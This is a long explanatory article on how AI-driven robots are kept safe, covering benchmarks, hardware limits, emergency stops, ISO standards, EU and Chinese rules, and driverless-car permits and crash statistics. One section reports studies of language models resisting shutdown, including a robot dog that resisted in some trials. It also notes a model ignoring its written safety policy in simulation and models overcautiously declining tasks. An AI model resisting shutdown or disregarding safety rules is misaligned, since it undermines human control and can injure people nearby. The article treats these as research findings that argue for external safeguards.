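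It is also unclear how much the gates themselves contributed, because the model controlling the arm also received the written safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy without the gates. They report that the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests in simulation, while the two GPT models with the fewest failures refused the rest themselves. A plain reminder to act safely might achieve part of the effect without the gates, and Grover notes that the same comparison is untested. The gates lengthened an average run only from 245 to 249 seconds, because the reviewing model returns a score instead of writing text. A general-purpose model in that role took about 20 seconds per review.

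A robot can avoid harm by doing nothing, so Zhu and colleagues also count safe successes. Dream-1, a commercial robot model, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded in only 28.2% of them. On the real arm, the four best models with gates succeeded in 11 of 13 tasks. The two they did not complete were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so they seem to have been more cautious around a real person. A kitchen robot that was similarly cautious might leave a knife on the table because a child is near, and the child could then pick it up.

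### How do researchers measure semantic safety?

When someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into their machines, they replied that the laws were in English and nobody could program that. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes this exchange and uses language models that can read such rules. It also introduces ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark for semantic safety, and tests "constitutions", which are written sets of rules for robots.

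The second version, published in September 2025 as *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), started from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals, because waiting for robots to cause accidents would be slow and cruel. AI models turned the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and people supplied the correct answers. A third part contained 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load. The model being tested had to point to objects that the robot could handle without breaking the rule.

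The scores are now out of date, but they show that models were much better at recognising general dangers, such as hot coffee near children, than at applying that knowledge to what a particular robot saw and could do. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text. In tests of the rules about the robot's body, even the best model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of cases.

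Google's newest results come from Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model released in July 2026 that plans a robot's task and leaves the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the values from Google's chart:

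| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google tested its own product, and a robot that scores 97.9% could still cause accidents. If errors were independent, it would follow 100 safety instructions in a row only about 12% of the time. The proximity score also doesn't distinguish false alarms, which waste time, from failures to detect people.

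Google introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the same release. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts that a task is impossible, and asks a human for help when unsure. These tasks are closer to the decisions at the table than answering a question about a photo is.

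The ASIMOV tests concentrate on injuries. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) also examines whether language models treat people differently because of who they are. It uses tasks a robot might perform around people, such as deciding how close to come, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. A second set of tasks tests whether the models can judge if an instruction is safe in context. Zhu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that robots run by such models may follow hazardous instructions, but note that such work mainly tests whether the model accepts a bad task. It provides less evidence about how the model handles a good task that becomes dangerous halfway through.

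Discrimination can become a physical hazard. Hundt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. If a robot relies on software with this flaw to slow down near people, it protects Black people less than others.

### Limits that no model can change

Barez argues that safety around people shouldn't depend on the AI being right. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake. He reasons that a model that misjudges a scene will also misjudge which precautions it needs, a weakness also seen in the refusal tests.

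Fixed limits are ordinary code, electronics or mechanical parts that cap what the motors do. To be independent of the model, they have to sit below it, where its output can't alter them. If the rule is to lift no more than 20 kilograms, a cap on motor torque can enforce it even when the model has mistaken a full crate for an empty one. A model can disregard a limit written into its prompt. In some of the LEASH simulations, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the written safety policy.

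Such limits are most useful against clumsiness. In real trials, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop, and Grok also hit the camera on the robot's wrist. Some of the harm the two models still caused with the gates in place came from unstable movement, which a check on meaning may approve because the intention looks fine.

But the limits do little about semantic hazards. In Grover's tests, software reduced any movement that was too fast or out of bounds, and the arm could still try to put the knife in the toy basket within those limits. The knife also changes what a force limit is worth. Pressure is force divided by contact area:

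$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

A force limit chosen for an empty gripper doesn't suit one that holds a knife. As an illustration, a blunt gripper that presses with 10 newtons on one square centimetre of skin produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals. The same force applied through one centimetre of a blade edge 0.1 millimetres wide produces 10 megapascals, 100 times as much.

A boundary along the edge of the table needs no AI, because the software only compares the arm's position with fixed coordinates. Barez's zones are harder to build, because the system has to locate the child and move the zones as the child moves. Google DeepMind says that its models' ability to stop for people is part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A strict zone would also prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup of coffee.

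### A stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation

Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close, but only if it detects the person. Utomo reports that the model's streaming service accepts one image per second. A child running at two metres per second covers two metres between images, twice the distance in Google's proximity test. An external stop, such as a button that cuts power to the arm, avoids this delay and doesn't rely on the model to decide when to stop.

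Another reason to keep the stop outside the model is that the model may resist shutdown. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested for similar behaviour in software, where a shutdown would interrupt a model's work on maths problems. When the instructions merely told Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow the shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 attempts. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000. It did so even when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearer instructions, in 500 attempts each.

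Google DeepMind concludes that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and that the test is little evidence of a drive to survive. A reader of the post objected that the models may still have reasoned that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, clearer wording solves one case, and the same reasoning could return wherever nobody has written a suitable instruction. A robot told to clear the table can't finish if someone switches it off, so almost any physical task creates this conflict.

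The result only partly carries over to robots. Palisade found that explicit instructions reduced the resistance but didn't end it in simulation. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, though it found that this wording worked better than Palisade's clarified instructions in the software test. Even a perfect record in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Developers should write clear shutdown instructions, since they take almost no effort, but a parent reaching for the stop button shouldn't have to depend on them. How to certify such a stop, and what happens if it makes a two-legged robot fall, are questions for safety standards.

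### Google's terms for its robot models

Developers also restrict how customers may use a model. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model of that name, prohibits its use in safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. It requires users to exercise discretion in other commercial or public settings. According to Utomo, Google also requires users to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people come near the robot, but this is because the robot has cameras and microphones.

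Clearing knives beside a child arguably falls under the ban, since a malfunction could foreseeably injure the child. But much housework involves glass, heat or sharp objects, so a broad reading of the ban would cover most of what people want a household robot to do. Under the terms, customers judge which tasks the ban covers. Google DeepMind states that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and that customers are responsible for using them safely.

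For the version of its VLA that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining three of the layers: a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. It evaluated that version mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and says its assessment does not cover the risks of moving around or controlling a whole body. A company that puts the model into a walking kitchen robot would have to assess those risks itself.

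## What must a robot prove before it works near people?

Before a company sells a robot for work near people, it normally has to show that the robot is unlikely to injure them. Engineers worked out how to show this for presses, saws and factory robots long before modern AI. Their methods suit machines that become harmless when someone cuts the power, but cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid makes it more dangerous, because it falls.

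### How machine safety works

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a moving arm, a hot drink or a heavy robot that might topple. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It lists the hazards for every intended use and every misuse it can reasonably foresee, estimates the risks, and decides which ones it must reduce. ISO 12100, the basic standard on the subject, ranks the ways to do so:

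1. Remove the hazard through design. The coffee robot could carry only cups with lids, and weaker motors would make its arms less able to hurt anyone.
2. Add protection against the hazards that remain, such as a fence, or a sensor that stops the robot when a child comes close.
3. Warn users about the rest. This comes last because people ignore warnings, and a four-year-old can't read them.

A protective function is an automatic response to danger, such as a stop triggered by a sensor. It puts the machine into a safe state, which usually means standing still without power. Functional safety means engineering such functions to a stated probability of failure. ISO 13849-1, which applies to all kinds of machinery, has five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, a common level for robots, a function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure is one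 that would keep the function from working when needed.

For one robot that works 2,000 hours a year, a million hours is 500 years. A large fleet gets there much sooner. With a failure rate $\lambda$, $n$ robots and $h$ hours of work per robot, the expected number of failures is

$$N = \lambda n h = 10^{-6} \times 100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 200$$

At the highest failure rate level d allows, about 200 robots in a fleet of 100,000 would lose their protective stop each year. Someone would be injured only if they needed the stop before anyone noticed the fault.

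Conformity assessment checks the finished machine and its documents against the requirements. The manufacturer or an independent body carries it out, depending on the law and the machine. For example, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS had certified its MR-1 robot arm to ISO 13849-1 and to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. All of the arm's safety functions reached level d.

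ISO standards are voluntary, but companies often can't avoid them. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a Korean conference that a company has to comply once a customer or regulator demands certification. Countries can also adopt an ISO standard as their own. In the EU, a machine that meets a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove safety another way, but then has to make the whole argument itself.

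### Which standard covers a humanoid?

The answer depends on where the robot works and whether it can stand without power.

| Robot | Standard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot, typically an arm | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | New edition published in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robot that stands without power | New ISO standard | Working draft |
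| Industrial mobile robot that must balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot, for example in a home or shop | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision awaiting final approval |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools and fences. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements. SGS tested a DOBOT robot arm against them and says its tests covered subjects including access control, identity checks and secure software updates. Such measures would make it harder for a person or a software agent to take over a robot with a stolen password.

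No published standard fully covers a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, explains why. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that must balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

In a kitchen, the same humanoid would be a service robot under ISO 13482. The final draft of that standard's revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use and the conditions under which a robot may touch people. It suits the coffee robot better than a factory standard does, but the existing standards still have gaps. According to IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active balancing. Prather, in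 *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, adds that they don't account for people who have no training with robots, which includes nearly everyone in a private home.

The distinction between industrial and service robots may also become less important. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is a working draft of rules common to both. It defines an industrial workplace as one that bars or restricts public access, so the boundary depends on who may be nearby rather than on the robot's shape.

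### How far away must a person be?

One way to protect people without a fence is to measure their distance and stop the robot before they can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The smallest permitted distance is the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$v_h$ is the person's speed and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system needs to detect the person and start braking, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop. The example assumes a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual value in safety standards, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. All values except the walking speed are illustrative.

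| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | How far the person walks before the robot is still | 0.80 m |
| $v_r T_r$ | How far the robot moves before it brakes | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can reach past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Error in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
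| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.40 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. A slower robot needs less room mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds, and the total distance drops to 0.88 metres.

If the robot relied on the one image per second that Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives when streaming, $T_r$ could rise to a second. The distance would then be about 3.7 metres, almost the length of a four-metre kitchen.

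### Why can't a humanoid just switch off?

The formula works only if the robot stays where it stopped. Industrial arms have brakes that hold the joints without power, and a robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright on its own. A two-legged robot may fall after it stops and hit the person the stop was supposed to protect.

A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to

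$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 530\ \text{J}$$

when it falls. This is slightly too high, because the centre of mass ends up a little above the floor. But the same robot walking at 1 metre per second has only 30 joules of kinetic energy, so the fall can involve about 18 times as much. If the robot topples like a rigid, even pole 1.8 metres tall, its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.8} \approx 7.3\ \text{m/s}$$

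or about 26 kilometres per hour. The knees and hips of a real robot would bend and change these numbers, but they would not make the fall harmless. A smaller robot is a real improvement. At 30 kilograms, with a centre of mass at 0.6 metres, the energy drops to about 177 joules, a third of the larger robot's.

People also have to keep farther away from a robot that can fall. Suppose the robot takes 1.5 seconds to hit the floor and can strike anything within 1.7 metres of its feet. Replacing the stopping time in the formula with the fall time, and the braking distance with the reach, increases $S_p$ from 1.4 to about 4.7 metres. No standard prescribes this calculation, but it shows that a distance chosen for a robot arm doesn't carry over to a humanoid.

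Machine safety has three categories of stop, and each has a problem on two legs:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, so the robot falls.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A humanoid could sit or kneel first, but this takes time and requires working balance software.
- Category 2 stops the movement and leaves the power on. The humanoid stands still, but only while its controller keeps balancing.

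The two gentler stops therefore depend on the software that may have caused the emergency. If the balance controller has failed, the robot may fall whichever button someone presses. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a scoping review of 121 studies, found that researchers were working on control that can cope with hardware failures and falls, but that research on humanoids had been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

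### A standard for robots that must balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for workplaces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that could topple without power. These can include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Franklin told the Korean conference that experts find it hard to agree on a definition of "humanoid" because robots have different numbers of arms and legs. A definition based on what happens without power avoids that dispute.

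The standard also excludes humanoids with stable wheeled bases, because they don't fall when they lose power. ISO is preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots of this kind.

The draft's exclusions matter more. It applies only where the public can't freely enter, so it doesn't cover a robot in a home, shop or hospital lobby. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. This may make sense because operated robots need different precautions, but a 60-kilogram humanoid falls with the same energy whether it is remote-controlled or autonomous.

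ISO approved the project in May 2025. By June 2026 the text had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee's national members comment on a draft. ISO's wider membership must still vote on it before publication. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, after 36 months of work by more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and calls that fast for a standard. The standard will cover only the robot. A second part, on safe installation in a particular workplace, will follow separately.

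### Why learned controllers are hard to certify

Engineers can estimate how often a safety relay fails by testing thousands of identical relays. For conventional safety software, they link each written requirement to the corresponding lines of code and tests. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, so it has no line of code for "stop in front of a child", and an unusual coat or a shadow may be enough to change how it responds.

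Testing alone can't easily make up for this. If a function runs for $t$ hours without a dangerous failure, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

To show that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, the manufacturer needs about three million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days, and they would have to work in places similar to those of future customers. After retraining the network, the manufacturer can't assume that the old result still holds.

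The models are also far from this standard. The best one in Google's proximity test was right in only 93.0% of cases. Even if a model missed only one person in 1,000, a robot that met ten people an hour would miss someone every 100 hours on average, 10,000 times as often as level d permits.

*Humanoid robot datasets*, an ISO committee draft, would set requirements for the quality, security and privacy of the data developers use to train and test humanoid models. Better records of that data could help an inspector work out why a robot failed to detect a child, but they would not show how often such failures will happen.

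The usual solution is to leave the learned controller uncertified and put a simpler safety layer below it. In the coffee robot, this would work as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes a movement, such as walking towards the table at 1 metre per second.
2. A certified scanner measures the distance to the nearest person.
3. A small program with fixed rules compares this distance with $S_p$. If the person is too close, it slows or stops the robot, whatever the policy proposed.

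Inspectors then only need to examine the scanner, the program and the brakes, and developers can retrain the policy without recertifying it. But the robot is slower and less useful, because the program can't distinguish a person who wants the coffee from one who is just passing, so it must stop for both. To hand over a cup, the robot has to switch to a mode that permits contact but limits force and speed.

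Mantis claims to have eliminated the conflict between safety and speed with an arm that detects nearby objects and can move at up to 10 metres per second. The arm still adjusts its speed when someone approaches, so the main gain is that it can work fast without a fence when nobody is near, which is useful in a factory. The company also promises that its technology will work for robots "in any form", but a certificate for an arm bolted to a base is weak evidence of safety in a robot that can fall over.

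The separate layer is much harder to build for a robot that has to balance, because a simple program can cut the power but can't easily keep a stumbling humanoid from falling. Manufacturers can try to certify the balance controller itself, even if it is a neural network. They can also make the robot so light and soft that a fall does little harm, put it on a stable base, or keep people away with barriers, as BMW did. Barriers are the easiest of these to certify, but they rule out tasks such as bringing someone coffee.

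### What will EU law require?

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces an older directive and sets general health and safety requirements, for which standards supply the details. For most robots, the manufacturer may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Under Annex I, however, an independent body must assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. When such a system is built into a machine, the body must assess that system but need not assess the rest of the machine.

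The legal requirement depends on what the learning system does. If a VLA chooses the coffee robot's movements but a conventional scanner stops the robot, the VLA doesn't ensure a safety function. If the VLA must also stop the robot in front of people, the outside assessment may become compulsory. Manufacturers thus have a second, legal reason to build a separate safety layer.

Balance control is harder to classify. A learned controller that keeps a humanoid upright looks like ordinary motion control, but it also prevents the robot from falling on someone, so an inspector could reasonably treat it as a safety function. The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that a network no longer evolves if it stops learning before it leaves the factory, as most robot policies today do. If that argument succeeded, many learned safety functions would be exempt from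 the stricter procedure, although they are just as hard to inspect as those that keep learning.

Annex III adds requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that ensures safety must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure these data remain available for a year. The limit on task and movement space is easy to meet for a welding robot, but the maker of a household robot that is supposed to learn new chores has to decide in advance what counts as its task.

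The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. It treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law on that product requires an independent assessment. The Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Robot makers will therefore have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation, but not the AI Act's high-risk rules, for at least the regulation's first 18 months.

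The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to balancing robots before the international safety standard for them is published. If ISO 25785-1 appears in May 2028, manufacturers will have worked under the Regulation for about 16 months without it. European standards bodies began work on their own version in January 2026, according to the German institute DIN. The Serbian institute ISS links this version to the Regulation, but notes that a European standard has harmonised status only once the Official Journal cites it. In the meantime, a company that wants to sell a two-legged robot in the EU has to argue from the Regulation's general requirements that the robot's falls are acceptably safe.

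None of this settles who pays after an accident, or whether a driverless vehicle needs a permit, which depend on other laws.

### China's recommended and mandatory standards

China has moved faster on standards specific to humanoids. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that an industry ministry committee presented the system in February 2026, after more than 120 institutions and companies had worked on it. It has six parts: common foundations, "brain-like" and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is a plan for which standards China needs, so a robot can't pass or fail it. In August, the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

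The first six national standards followed in October 2026 and take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a general part, four parts on perception, planning, movement and handling objects, and a specification for testing in simulation. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, gives some of their values:

| Subject | Value |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s |
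| Top speed on flat ground without a load | at least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | at least 200 per second |
| Time to recalculate whole-body movement | at most 20 milliseconds |
| Success in grasping a rigid object with one arm | at least 90% |
| Success in grasping a soft or fragile object | at least 85% |

Most of these values measure whether a robot works and give little indication of whether it is safe. A robot that succeeds with 85% of fragile objects has only about a 20% chance of picking up ten glasses without a failed grasp. E Lei, who leads standards work at the Beijing centre that headed the drafting of the movement part, describes the figures as minimum requirements.

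The speed limit concerns safety, but it is only a recommended maximum in a recommended standard, even though Beijing Daily calls it a "red line". Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the official number of the perception part as GB/T 48317.2, and the "T" marks a recommendation in Chinese standards. The limit also does not protect people if the robot falls. A 60-kilogram humanoid moving at 0.5 metres per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, about one seventieth of what it can release by toppling over.

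Mandatory rules are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 MIIT published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice about nine proposed mandatory standards for humanoids. It invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on the standards, so manufacturers don't have to follow any of them yet. One would cover electrical safety and another mechanical safety, which is the obvious place for rules on falling.

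A third would cover ethics. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe its planned contents in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. A robot would have to make clear that it is a robot whenever it is switched on, and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Users would be able to turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch, and manufacturers would have to prevent it from encouraging emotional dependence.

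The ethics standard would also require each robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators trace a machine after an accident. Manufacturers would have to encrypt biometric data, protect private situations automatically and make sure that all data on a scrapped robot is permanently erased. An inspector can check for an off switch or a code in minutes, but testing whether a robot encourages emotional dependence is much harder because the effect may take months to appear and vary between users.

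Two days before the notice, China's science ministry had issued ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines also call for human oversight and clear signs that a robot is a robot. This overlap suggests the identity rule has support beyond the industry ministry.

The Russian news site 72news.ru, citing the agency RIA Novosti, reports that the drafters would have 18 months for each of the nine standards. If all nine projects began immediately and stayed on schedule, the texts would be ready around June 2028, a month after ISO's target for balancing robots. China expects to make 100,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, its factories would build another 150,000 in those 18 months.

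## Who may let a machine act without a human in charge?

A safety certificate shows that a machine meets a standard, but it doesn't establish whether the machine may work with nobody in charge. For most robots, no public office decides that. Driverless cars are the main exception because they use public roads, where governments can require a permit. California has issued permits for them since 2014, and its rules are the most developed example of a government granting autonomy in steps.

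### Permits in three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026 that require every company to go through the same stages in the same order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

| Stage | Who is in charge in the car | Miles needed to move up, car | Miles needed to move up, heavy truck |
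|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A person who can take over | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Nobody | – | – |

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to examine it. Before deployment, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury. The rules don't define "unreasonable", so officials have to use their judgment, whereas a protective stop on a factory robot has to meet a numerical failure rate.

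A permit covers only certain conditions. One entry on a 2025 California DMV list names cities from Bell to West Hollywood and allows driving there at any hour, at all speeds and in rain or fog. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under the 2026 rules, a company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, even a change in the days of operation. Covington warns that each modification brings new mileage and paperwork requirements.

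The DMV may revoke a company's permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard, and it can now choose milder measures, such as requiring a smaller fleet or lower speeds, or banning driving in bad weather. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send its manufacturer a notice, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours.

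The best-known demotion came under the older rules. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The two disagreed on whether Cruise had shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it had formally fallen back to the bottom stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

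A driverless car should normally pull over after a crash, so the woman's further injuries came from a manoeuvre that engineers had designed for safety. A humanoid that sits down in an emergency could similarly injure a child standing behind it.

Few companies reach the top stage. In California's 2024 figures, Movemnt counted 31 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, six with permits for driverless testing and three with permission to deploy. The leader is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By September 2026 it offered driverless rides in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). State data show 1,528,823 rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But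 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Texas keeps a public register of the vehicles that companies may run there without a driver. On 11 November 2026, it listed 1,302 from Tesla and 1,297 from Waymo, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). But the register doesn't record how many of these vehicles are in service or whether a safety employee rides in them, so it can't show which company operates more autonomously.

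California's rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge them in court and that leading politicians want to overturn them.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

The 50,000 miles in California's rules prove very little about injuries. If a car has a probability $p$ of a crash in each mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

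$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it follows the same logic as the estimate for a protective stop that runs for $t$ hours without failing. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, a company can rule out only rates above one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about one per 265,000 miles. A new system would need around 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it is no worse than those drivers.

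American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. All the companies with testing permits in California together drove just over 9 million test miles in a year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). At that pace, driving 300 million miles would take them about 33 years.

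A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably still fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 300 million miles, so its chance of having none is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. After one death, the company would need about 474 million miles in total, and after two, about 630 million. The company also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's software wasn't at fault, but the statistics for human drivers include crashes they didn't cause.

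Software updates also make the earlier miles weaker evidence, just as retraining does for a robot's test record.

Most of the proof that a system is safe therefore has to come after its company gets permission to run it. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months, more than five times what all permit holders in California drive in a year of testing. The permit stages limit how many people an unsafe system can hurt while the evidence builds up, but they can't establish safety in advance.

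### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five American cities. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre y ahora prepara* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with people driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. At intersections, they had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

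Chance can't explain these results. At 0.67 per million, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15%. The results also agree with a peer-reviewed 2025 analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in which Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles. That figure is less certain, because serious crashes are rare and the distance was much shorter. The study also wasn't independent, since Waymo's own researchers wrote it using the company's data.

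Measuring injury crashes per mile helps Waymo somewhat, because nobody inside an empty car can get hurt, while a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. But even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and produced no injury crashes, the other half would have a rate of 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate. The result for pedestrians doesn't depend on who is in the car.

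The human figure is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and it depends partly on estimates of crashes that people never reported. Beating it doesn't prove that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful, sober person. The 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so the data don't settle the rate of deaths alone. The data also come from a whole service, with mapped streets and remote staff, in places Waymo chose. They are a good reason to let Waymo continue there, but they provide little evidence about a different company's cars or a city with heavy snow.

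### Drones beyond the operator's sight

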